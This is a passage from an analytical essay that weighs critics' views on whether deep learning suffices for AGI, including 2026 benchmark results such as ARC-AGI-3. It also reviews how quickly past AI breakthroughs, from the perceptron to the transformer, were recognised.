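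He has worked on methods for this since the 1980s, when he and Andrew Barto developed temporal difference learning, which improves a prediction by moving it toward a later one. For example, a program might estimate its chance of winning a game at 50 percent, and then at 70 percent one move later. With a step size of 0.1, it raises the earlier estimate to 52 percent (0.5 + 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.52) without waiting for the game to end.

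Neural networks can make these estimates, so Sutton's approach is compatible with deep learning, but he thinks standard deep learning needs repair. In 2024 he and his colleagues at the University of Alberta reported in *Nature* that standard deep networks gradually lose the ability to learn when they are trained on one task after another. Randomly resetting a few little-used units kept the networks learning.

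Developers have already adopted part of Sutton's advice by using reinforcement learning on mathematical problems and programming tasks, which gives an LLM a goal and lets it learn from consequences. Patel suggested in the interview that imitating people could give a system a useful starting point for learning from experience, and Sutton disagreed. Results since then support Patel's view. The systems that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 all began as models trained to predict text. A better test would compare them with a system that had learned only from experience, using a similar amount of computation, but nobody has trained one.

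Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has a less specific complaint. He told Patel that today's models generalise far worse than people do. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and Transformer quotes him as saying "it’s back to the age of research again, just with big computers." He described the goal as a system that can learn a job the way a bright teenager can, but he hasn't published a method for building it.

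Sutskever's claim about generalisation would be wrong if a model could learn new skills from as little experience as people need. Astra's results come close to showing this for short games. Astra used about 52 percent fewer actions per level on average than people did, although ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people because a model might need far more exploration to solve the same game. But Astra could do this only after training on vastly more text than anyone could read, so Sutskever can still say that the training itself is inefficient.

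His claim that progress now depends on research is much harder to refute, because almost any improvement in a model can count as research. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, has bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on its predecessors. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus takes this as an admission that scaling has failed. But Altman could expect another big improvement without thinking that AGI requires it, and a successor to the transformer would very likely still be deep learning.

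### Symbols around the network

Gary Marcus wants hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic methods such as logic or program search. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he would use neural networks for pattern recognition and classical AI to help with planning and reasoning. He adds that deep learning isn't dead, and that forms of it that work better with symbols may eventually thrive.

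His evidence includes the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 3 discs take 7 moves and 10 take 1,023. A short program can solve the puzzle for any number of discs. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that LLMs could solve small versions but failed completely on larger ones.

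Marcus also cites a Tufts University study of robot models that turn images and instructions into movements. On a three-block Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that was new to both, the hybrid succeeded 78 percent of the time and the neural models never did. The hybrid also used nearly 100 times less energy. But the Tower of Hanoi is nearly ideal for a symbolic planner, because its rules are exact and complete. The study is weaker evidence about tasks like managing a team, for which nobody can write down the rules.

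Marcus argues that AI companies have quietly taken his advice. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports his claim that since late 2023 they have been surrounding their models with conventional software while telling the public a simpler story about scale. This software, called a harness, passes information to the model, carries out its requests and manages its memory. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its programming assistant Claude Code, more than 500,000 lines of code. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4 percent of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

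We can learn little from that figure about where the assistant's ability comes from. A car contains far more metal than fuel, but the fuel supplies the energy. The Infobae column makes a useful comparison with the expert systems of the 1980s, whose rules contained the specialist's knowledge. In a modern assistant, the model supplies that knowledge, while the harness handles permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. This is a hybrid by a broad definition, but not one in which classical AI does the reasoning.

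Astra is a better test of Marcus's view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI model builds and manipulates symbolic world models. He has a point, because he had long argued that such models would matter. But in the main tests Astra wrote its symbols as ordinary notes, and the harness had no logic engine or even a way to run code. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, a neural network learned to produce these symbols and reason with them. This supports his claim that AI needs symbols but counts against his claim that it needs separate symbolic machinery to handle them.

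Marcus says the key question is how robust this ability is. He expects Astra to do best where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. His doubts are reasonable. If a network on its own could plan reliably in such tasks, that would be strong evidence against his view, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are too controlled to provide it.

The two sides may also be closer than their arguments suggest. In *Yann LeCun, longtime critic of neurosymbolic approaches, changes teams*, Marcus reports that LeCun has joined a company whose plans sound neurosymbolic to Marcus and resemble the design he proposed in 2020.

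### Program search guided by networks

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, gives a more detailed account of what deep learning lacks. In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, he describes a trained network as a curve fitted to data, which gives good answers only near its training examples. Chollet thinks intelligence requires extracting reusable ideas from experience and recombining them on the spot to handle something new. He thinks deep networks can do the first, though they need far too much data, and that classic deep learning can't do the second at all.

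A neural network can learn to sort lists of five numbers from a huge number of examples, but it will still make occasional mistakes, and it needs retraining for lists of ten. A few lines of code can sort a list of any length correctly. Chollet would therefore have AI systems solve new problems by searching for a short program that reproduces the examples they are given. This approach, called program synthesis, can work with as few as two or three examples.

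The difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 50 basic operations to choose from at each step, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. Chollet would have a neural network suggest promising steps, as a programmer's intuition does. If the network narrowed the choice to three operations at each step, only 3^10 = 59,049 programs would remain, and a computer could test all of them almost instantly. But the search would miss the answer if the network ruled out a step that the right program needs. Chollet also wants systems to save useful pieces of code in a shared library, so that each problem has to be solved only once. He calls program synthesis a complement to deep learning and does not expect it to replace deep learning.

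The ARC-AGI tests measure the ability that Chollet thinks is missing. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Between 2019 and 2025, developers scaled up LLMs roughly 50,000-fold, but without extra reasoning the models' scores on the first version rose only from 0 to about 10 percent. This was strong evidence for his view. But in December 2024, OpenAI previewed o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more computation.

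ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24 percent in that year's competition, which limited how much computation entrants could use. It describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system improves its solution to each puzzle step by step. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with games, and the top models scored below 1 percent at its release. Chollet said at the time that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

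The improvement took months. ARC Prize's *Results* includes these scores from 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

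Part of the jump in the last column came from a change of harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the one the benchmark supports. That score is fairer to compare with the July models' scores, and it is still a huge improvement. But the adapter adds no knowledge of the games. It mostly lets the model keep its earlier work between moves, as people do.

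ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and does not claim that Astra has reached it. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected, and he moved his forecast for AGI earlier.

These results refute some of the textbook's claims about LLMs, including that they are helpless when a problem has no direct equivalent in their training data. Chollet's view that intelligence requires recombining ideas on the spot survives, because he classes long chains of reasoning as a kind of search and so can count o3 and its successors as having added the missing ability. In one set of tests where Astra could run code, it wrote its own planners and search programs for each game. That looks a lot like program search guided by a neural network,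 but the network learned to do it through training, and nobody had to design a separate search system around it.

Symbolic methods alone have also made some progress. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver without any neural network. It scored 13 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24 percent, it scored 31.5 percent in the competition. So a hybrid can do better than its neural part alone when computation is limited. Frontier models score about three times as high but use far more computation.

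### A test case: proofs checked by Lean

Suppose a language model writes mathematical proofs in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks every step. Someone who favours deep learning might call this a network with a tool, much like an accountant with a calculator. Marcus could call it a hybrid, because Lean is a purely symbolic program.

If the model writes a complete proof and Lean only checks it at the end, Lean is clearly a tool, because removing it would leave the same proof, though people would have to check it themselves. But if the model makes hundreds of attempts and Lean rejects the bad ones, the system depends on Lean, even though Lean contributes no mathematical ideas. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of being right. Then 500 attempts will include at least one correct proof with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99 percent. Without Lean or another reliable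 way to recognise the correct proof, the user would have to pick an attempt at random and would be right about 1 percent of the time.

This second arrangement is a hybrid by any reasonable definition. It is close to what Chollet recommends, because a Lean proof is a kind of program and the neural network guides the search for it. It also fits the description of the current recipe, since that recipe includes tools.

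Lean can also supply the rewards during training. The model then improves by writing proofs that Lean accepts, and afterwards it may be able to prove theorems without Lean. In that case the ability is in the network's weights, which Lean helped to train. We can't tell which of these arrangements produced a proof just from knowing that it has passed Lean, as the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture has.

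In all three, the network supplies the ideas, so deep learning provides much of the capability, whichever label one prefers. The dispute matters more for tasks outside mathematics, where there is often no equivalent of Lean. A system whose success depends on a perfect checker may do much worse at writing a business plan than at proving a theorem.

### Continual learning

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, points out in the discussion of his post *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that people did mathematics long before proof checkers like Lean existed. He thinks people can keep building new concepts on top of one another for years, and that LLMs can't.

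An LLM's weights stay frozen once developers deploy it, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026). Anything new must then fit in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. Patel has called this lack of continual learning a huge problem, and Sutskever agreed with him, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei is more optimistic and has said his company has evidence to the contrary.

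Byrnes argues that imitation can't fill this gap. If a network learns an Atari game by changing its weights over a million rounds, a transformer trained to imitate the record of its play may copy the moves well. But Byrnes predicts that the transformer won't keep improving past the best play in the record, as the original network would. The transformer's weights are frozen after training, so it would have to use only its temporary activity to reproduce what the original network achieved through a long series of weight changes that built on one another.

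A transformer with 100 layers can perform about 100 steps in sequence before it produces the next token. It can perform more by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, which is how reasoning models solve long problems. Byrnes thinks this doesn't help with truly new concepts. In his thought experiment, developers train an LLM on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then put several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices, and the model's weights contain neither concept. For each new token, the model has to make sense of the whole subject again within its 100 or so steps. Byrnes says that any notes it writes only make the textbook longer. A person would learn the basics in the first few weeks, and could then read the later chapters with a brain changed by that learning.

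The most persistent objector in the discussion replies that the notes needn't be like a textbook, because a model could learn through reinforcement learning to write explanations that its own early layers can process quickly, and to try a different explanation when one fails. The stored activity from those notes would then have much the same effect as changed weights. The objector also doubts that automating AI research would require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the field already has most of the concepts it needs. I find this second reply more convincing, since it doesn't depend on how well an untested kind of note-taking would work.

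Most practical work fits the objector's view. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as context management. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that better notes, memory and long context windows will make this kind of learning quite useful over 2026 and 2027, without any new algorithm. Other researchers do change the weights. In February 2026, the company Sakana presented a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of weight changes for an LLM. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning either.

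Byrnes's thought experiment would make a good test. If the model mastered linear algebra from the textbooks and then extended it, he would be wrong. Nobody had run the experiment at the time of the discussion, so the evidence is indirect. Astra's ability to learn new games with frozen weights counts against any general claim that LLMs can't learn from context, but each game involves only a few new ideas, and Byrnes's argument is about subjects with many layers of them. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are more of a problem for him because he had supported his argument by citing the lack of useful new concepts from LLMs, though a proof can settle a famous question by combining known ideas in a new way.

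The argument is also limited to models with frozen weights. Byrnes accepts that a program that repeatedly gathered new data and retrained an LLM would be a different case. He doubts that such a loop could produce new concepts without outside help, but he concluded with "Time will tell!" when a commenter pressed him on this.

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a learning algorithm more like the one in the human cortex, which he believes is fairly uniform and starts out with more or less random connections. The brain is proof that such an algorithm exists, but not that researchers will find it soon. The algorithm would replace most of what defines today's systems, including pretraining on human text and frozen weights, but it might not replace deep learning. Byrnes expects real continual learning to arrive as code written in PyTorch, perhaps with steps of gradient descent or temporal difference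 learning. If that code trained a network with many layers, Byrnes would be predicting that AGI will be built with deep learning, despite his criticism of LLMs.

### Deep networks as a poor basis for AGI

*The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that deep neural networks in general, not just LLMs, are poor candidates for AGI. Sublime's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be able to do any intellectual task that a person can, but faster and better. It must also be general, adaptable and creative, with common sense and a long-term memory that keeps it from repeating its mistakes.

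Game-playing systems provide some of the evidence. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that taught itself Go, played about 196 million games in training. Sublime calculates that a person would need almost 45,000 years to play that many at two hours a game. AlphaStar, which beat professionals at the video game StarCraft II, could at first play only one of the game's three races and only on maps it knew, whereas human beginners cope easily with a new map.

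These were real weaknesses of those systems, but they don't show that all deep networks must share them. The designers trained AlphaStar for a single game, so its failure elsewhere is not very surprising. The paper's list of requirements is a better test, and a network-based system that met all of them would refute its thesis. LLMs now handle a wide range of tasks, adapt to unfamiliar games and produce original proofs. Long-term memory is the clearest remaining gap, though a system that keeps good notes may avoid repeating its mistakes. The case against deep networks is therefore much weaker than it was in 2024.

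### The critics compared

| Critic | Missing ability | Proposed remedy | Share of deep learning retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Understanding and planning in the physical world; lasting memory | World models trained on video and actions with JEPA | Nearly all |
| Sutton | Learning from consequences throughout a system's life | Reinforcement learning from experience, without imitating text first | Most, with changes that keep networks able to learn |
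| Sutskever | Generalising as well as people do; continual learning | New research, with no published method | Probably most |
| Marcus | Reliable reasoning and planning | Hybrid systems with explicit symbolic methods | One major component, mainly for pattern recognition |
| Chollet | Recombining ideas on the spot, with little data | Program search guided by neural networks | One major component, for perception and for guiding the search |
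| Byrnes | Building new concepts on one another over long periods | A brain-like learning algorithm that nobody has found yet | Little of the current recipe, but possibly gradient descent |
| Sublime | Adaptability, common sense and long-term memory, among others | No specific replacement | Little or none as the basis of AGI |

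## Were AI's own breakthroughs recognised when they happened?

Most of the critics think AGI still needs an idea that today's systems lack. That idea may already have been published, so it matters how good researchers are at noticing such ideas. They recognised the importance of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, within months in 2012, but took much longer to see how much the transformer could do. They have also wrongly thought several other methods decisive.

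### The perceptron

In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, published the perceptron, an early neural network with a single layer of adjustable weights. A unit outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. After a wrong answer, the learning rule adds the inputs to the weights if the output should have been 1, and subtracts them if it should have been 0. At a demonstration that July, a version running on an IBM computer learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right after about 50 attempts. The New York Times reported that the US Navy, which paid for the research, expected the machine would eventually walk, talk, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

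In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such networks can't do. The best-known example of these limits is "exclusive or", which should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so t ≥ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so a > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so b > t.
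- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so a + b ≤ t.

The second and third lines together give a + b > 2t, and 2t is at least t because t isn't negative. So a + b would have to be both greater than t and no greater than t, which is impossible. A second layer solves the problem easily, with one unit that detects whether at least one input is 1, another that detects whether both are, and an output unit that subtracts the second from the first.

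Rosenblatt knew that extra layers would help, but nobody had a good way to train them, partly because a perceptron's output jumps from 0 to 1. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it to work out how to adjust the weights. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert wrote that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, though they called this an intuition that researchers should test. According to MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017), the book led most people to give up on neural networks entirely.

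The proofs in *Perceptrons* still hold, but Minsky and Papert's intuition about deeper networks was wrong and probably did more harm than the proofs. The Navy's expectations for Rosenblatt's perceptron look absurd for a machine that sorted cards, but his basic idea of learning weights from examples is now standard.

### Backpropagation

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* in 1986 that backpropagation could train networks with hidden layers. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the way of computing derivatives that backpropagation relies on in 1970, and Paul Werbos had described it in a doctoral thesis in 1974, but hardly anyone working on neural networks noticed.

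Many researchers were excited about backpropagation at once in 1986, although MIT Technology Review describes it as lying in wait for 26 years, which is true of its commercial success. A conference on neural networks, now called NeurIPS, began in 1987, and by 1989 Yann LeCun had trained a convolutional network to read handwritten postcodes. The blog post *Rodney Brooks sounds cautionary note* (2023) reproduces the roboticist's list of technologies that made people expect AGI much too soon, which includes the neural networks of this period. But in 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks couldn't account for the structure of thought. Minsky and Papert reissued their book that year and commented that little of significance had changed since 1969.

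Neural networks had limited success in the 1990s and 2000s. Computers were slow, data sets were small, and the error signal faded on its way back through a deep network. Most networks used a smooth function whose slope is at most 0.25. If the weights are around 1, each layer multiplies the signal by 0.25 or less, so after ten layers at most about a millionth is left and the early layers learn almost nothing. Other methods, such as support vector machines, did as well or better on the data available and were easier to analyse.

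Researchers who switched to those methods were responding sensibly to the results they had. Faster chips, more data and a different function, with a slope of 1 for all positive inputs, later removed most of the difficulty. So specialists recognised backpropagation fairly promptly, but much of the field then wrote it off.

### AlexNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues assembled. From 2010, teams competed each year to sort its images into 1,000 categories. An answer counted as right if the correct label was among the program's five best guesses. The winning error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the deep convolutional network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, and the runner-up's was 26.2 percent. At the previous year's pace of 2.4 points,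 AlexNet's improvement would have taken more than four years.

Almost everyone who worked on image recognition understood the importance of AlexNet's win in 2012. Quartz reports that every winning team from the next year on used deep learning and that Google hired all three of AlexNet's creators. By 2015 the winning error rate was 3.6 percent. Outsiders noticed quickly too. Gary Marcus recalls in *Deep Learning*, his appraisal from the end of 2017, that the technique made the front page of The New York Times before 2012 was over. Marcus had predicted in 2012 that deep learning would run into limits, but he agreed that it was real progress.

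AlexNet is the best example of early recognition in AI. Recognition came within months of its decisive demonstration, but more than 20 years after the main ideas. AlexNet was a larger version of LeCun's convolutional network of the 1980s, trained by backpropagation on two GPUs. Dan Cireşan and colleagues had already won smaller image contests with similar networks. Anyone who waits for a similar demonstration will easily recognise the next breakthrough, but no sooner than everyone else.

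### The transformer

In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer mainly as a model for translation. It scored 28.4 BLEU on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points higher than any earlier system. BLEU runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with human ones. The largest version trained in three and a half days on eight GPUs, using far less computation than competing models had. The team also tried the design on parsing sentences and planned to extend it to images, audio and video. They evidently expected it to be useful beyond translation, but they didn't predict a system that would hold conversations, write software and prove theorems.

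Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, had published a paper on self-attention in 2016 but couldn't interest his collaborators in taking it further. His father, a computational linguist, doubted that it made sense to abandon the recurrent networks then standard for language. The transformer paper won none of the three best paper awards at the 2017 NeurIPS conference.

Writers looking for the next big idea at the time missed the transformer. MIT Technology Review's article suggested that deep learning might be at the end of a revolution, and didn't mention the transformer, which had appeared three months earlier. It recommended looking for "smart people plugging away on ideas that don't really work yet", and its examples were Hinton's capsule networks and an algorithm that builds a library of small programs. This advice would have ruled out the transformer, which already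 worked. In December 2017 François Chollet wrote that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. He may have been right about those, but the next big gains came from text.

Language researchers recognised the transformer's importance within about 16 months of its publication. OpenAI released the first GPT, a transformer trained on thousands of books, in June 2018. Google's BERT followed in October and set records on 11 language tasks. It raised the best average score on GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, by more than seven points. Kaddour, Harris and colleagues (2023) write in *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* that LLMs went from non-existent to ubiquitous in machine-learning discussion within a few years.

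Sixteen months after the transformer was introduced and two days before BERT appeared, the investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, told an audience that deep learning was the only breakthrough in AI's history. According to Quartz, he said everything since was "mere applications" of it and people shouldn't expect "a renaissance age with a zillion discoveries."

Lee has a good defence. A transformer is a deep network, so LLMs could be one more application of the 2012 breakthrough, and on that reading nothing since 2018 has proved Lee wrong. But that reading makes the claim nearly empty. If anything with many layers and gradients counts as an application, "only one breakthrough" is compatible with almost any amount of change. A listener who concluded that no new design would matter much would have been badly misled, even if the transformer deserves only part of the credit for what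 followed.

Within two years of the transformer's publication, people who built language systems knew it was their best tool, but almost no one else recognised its importance. Hardly anyone expected it to become the basis of most general-purpose AI.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The failures in the other direction were just as serious. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, which programmers write after interviewing the specialist, and chains them together to reach a conclusion. MYCIN, built at Stanford in the 1970s, used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics. In a blind test on ten meningitis cases, published in 1979, outside experts judged 65 percent of its treatments acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 percent of those chosen by Stanford's own specialists.

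Expert systems also made money. By 1986, XCON, which worked out the components needed for each customer's computer, was saving Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year. People who thought this technology would transform medicine and office work had better evidence than the Navy had in 1958. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls the promise that expert systems would capture all the knowledge of experts and let companies lay off their workers.

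Expert systems failed mostly because they were hard to maintain. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and about half of them changed every year. With 6,000 rules, about 18 million pairs might conflict. The systems also had no other way to handle a case that fitted none of their rules. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987. Rule-based programs are still useful for narrow jobs such as calculating taxes, but few researchers now regard them as a route to AGI.

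Japan made a larger bet on the same tradition with its Fifth Generation project. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched it in 1982 as a ten-year programme to build computers that would carry out many logical inferences in parallel, and eventually understand speech and translate languages. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a 1983 book that Japan could dominate computing. The United States and Britain started large research programmes partly in response.

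The Japanese government spent about $400 million on the project. Its engineers built fast parallel inference machines, but by 1992 ordinary chips had improved so much that special hardware offered little advantage, and the ministry gave the software away. The engineers had measured progress in logical inferences per second, which can increase even if a machine has no useful knowledge to infer from. Most historians of computing now see the project as a failure by its original ambitions, though it trained many engineers and advanced parallel programming. The ministry's next programme included neural networks.

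### Capsule networks

The people behind expert systems and the Fifth Generation mostly belonged to the logic-inspired tradition, so a supporter of deep learning might blame their mistakes on the wrong philosophy. Capsule networks are harder to explain this way, because they came from Hinton.

Hinton thought that convolutional networks handled viewpoint badly. A network can learn to recognise a face from its eyes, nose and mouth without keeping good track of how they fit together. In *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017) proposed replacing single units with capsules, small groups of units that output a list of numbers, or vector. The vector's length represents the probability that an object is present, and its direction represents properties such as position, size and tilt. Capsules for a nose and a mouth each use their vectors to predict the position and tilt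 of the whole face. If their predictions agree, the network sends more of their output to the face capsule.

A formula then shrinks the combined vector from length s to length s²/(1 + s²), which is always below 1. If the nose and mouth capsules both send (1, 0), the total is (2, 0), which has length 2, so the face capsule's output has length 4/5 = 0.8. If one sends (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0), the total is zero and the network detects no face.

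The results were good on a small scale. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network misclassified 0.25 percent of the test images, compared with 0.39 percent for an ordinary convolutional network. It had 8.2 million weights, and the ordinary network had 35.4 million. On pairs of overlapping digits, the capsules reduced the error from 8.1 to 5.2 percent. When Sabour and colleagues tested networks on slightly distorted digits that they had not been trained on, a capsule network got 79 percent right, compared with 66 percent for an ordinary one.

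Shortly before the paper appeared, Hinton told MIT Technology Review that "this thing just has to be right" and that its failure to work so far was "just a temporary annoyance." According to the article, he had been in the same position with backpropagation for nearly 30 years. That is a poor reason for confidence, because although an idea that doesn't work yet might turn out like backpropagation, most such ideas never work.

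Capsule networks have not worked on a large scale. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (2023), Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues report that major efforts to scale them had failed, and argue that the original design probably cannot be scaled. They found that the networks don't form the hierarchy of parts and wholes they were built to form. *Vanishing Activations* (2023) notes that capsules still hold records on small tests with unfamiliar viewpoints, and suggests that a modified version could compete with modern networks.

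Google researchers presented both capsules and the transformer at NeurIPS in 2017. Sabour and colleagues even described their capsule routing method as a kind of attention. Geoffrey Hinton, who has perhaps the best record of backing an unfashionable idea in AI, worked at Google, as did the transformer's inventors, but he was publicly certain about capsules.

### Rodney Brooks's forecast

On 1 January 2018, Brooks, who had directed MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot company iRobot, published a table of dated predictions that he promised to review every year until 2050. He predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge, not before 2023 but by 2027. He didn't name it, but said that someone was already working on it and that papers about it had already been published. He also predicted that many people would claim to have found it before 2023,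 and that they would all be wrong.

A commenter whom Brooks addressed as Yann objected that deep learning wasn't going away. The commenter thought supervised learning, in which people label the training examples, might fade, but the general idea of assembling adjustable parts and tuning them with gradients would last, just as heat engines in general remained after steam engines mostly disappeared. Brooks replied that he had meant only that the hype would move on to a new "poster child" for AI, which applicants to graduate school would mention more often than deep learning.

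Brooks's later reviews show that he did not recognise the answer when it arrived. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (Brooks, 2022), he named three candidates: transformers, unsupervised learning (which needs no labels) and foundation models (large trained models that people adapt to many uses). He thought there was something in the language models, but "nothing as astounding or important as people imagine." All three candidates seemed to him to be derivatives of deep learning, and he wrote that he would probably have to give himself "a bad grade" if nothing else turned up.

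A year later, a month after ChatGPT's release, Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, reported that many people were converging on neurosymbolic AI. He predicted that LLMs "may find a niche" but would not be the foundation for generally intelligent systems. By January 2024, he was calling ChatGPT and its relatives "the indisputable next big thing" (Brooks, 2024). In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he counts his original prediction as correct, but says he was lucky with the date and had no idea the next big thing would be LLMs (Brooks, 2026).

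The obvious objection is that LLMs are themselves deep learning, so they can't be "beyond" it in the usual sense of the word. Whether Brooks was right depends on which version of his prediction one marks:

| Part of the forecast | If a new poster child is enough | If it must go beyond deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| A next big thing emerges between 2023 and 2027 | Correct (LLMs in 2023) | Not yet, with a year left |
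| Papers about it existed by January 2018 | Correct (the transformer paper) | Unknown |
| Claims made before 2023 don't pan out | Doubtful, since people were already making them for LLMs | Correct so far |

Whether LLMs count makes a large difference to Brooks's score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Brooks gave no probability, but suppose he had put 80 percent on the first row. If LLMs count, he scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they don't and nothing else that qualifies appears by the end of 2027, he scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, which is 16 times as high for the same forecast and events.

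Brooks explained the lenient version of his forecast to the commenter within days or weeks of making it, so he didn't invent it after the fact. But his 2022 remark about a bad grade shows that he had also hoped for something more radical. On a fair reading, he predicted the timing of a new wave of excitement well but has so far been wrong about a departure from deep learning. Only the second part matters much to the question of what AGI will contain.

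The claim about published papers deserves less credit than it seems to. New ideas usually take years to catch on, so almost anything that became popular by 2027 would already have had papers about it in 2018. Capsules, neurosymbolic AI and world models would all have satisfied the claim. Brooks's later account also makes the claim sound more specific by changing "published papers" to "the key paper".

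Even a correct forecast of this kind gives little help in finding the paper. NeurIPS alone accepted nearly 700 papers in 2017, so a random pick from them had about a 0.15 percent chance of being the transformer paper. Brooks had done far better than chance by 2022, when the transformer was on his list of three candidates, but he still didn't believe it was the breakthrough.

### Can the cases recognised early support a rule?

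AlexNet and the transformer shared two advantages. Each clearly beat its rivals on a hard test that they had also been trying to win, so nobody had to rely on its inventors' claims. Other researchers could also repeat the result within weeks on chips they could buy. A natural rule is to take a technique seriously when it makes a large gain on a shared benchmark.

| Case | Large gain on a hard, shared test within two years? | Central to AI today? |
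|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | No | Only as an ancestor |
| Backpropagation | No | Yes |
| AlexNet | Yes | Its methods are |
| Transformer | Yes | Yes |
| Expert systems | Arguably, with MYCIN | No |
| Fifth Generation | No | No |
| Capsule networks | No | No |

The rule needs care even in these cases, because a large percentage improvement on an easy test is weak evidence. AlexNet made 42 percent fewer errors than the runner-up, a gain of about 11 images in every 100. Capsules made 36 percent fewer errors than the ordinary network on MNIST, but that gain was only 14 images in every 10,000. MNIST was almost solved by then, and a combination of several ordinary networks had already done slightly better than the capsules.

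People can also overrate a technique after a spectacular win on a hard test. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and its Watson system beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Brooks recalls in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* that IBM expected Watson to be assisting doctors within as little as 18 months, and that the general expectations about medicine didn't come true. Neither machine's methods spread far beyond the kind of problem it was built for. By contrast, convolutional networks soon worked on many kinds of image, and BERT improved results on 11 language tasks at once. Success on several unrelated tasks is therefore probably better evidence of a breakthrough than one big win, but it takes longer to appear, so recognition comes later.

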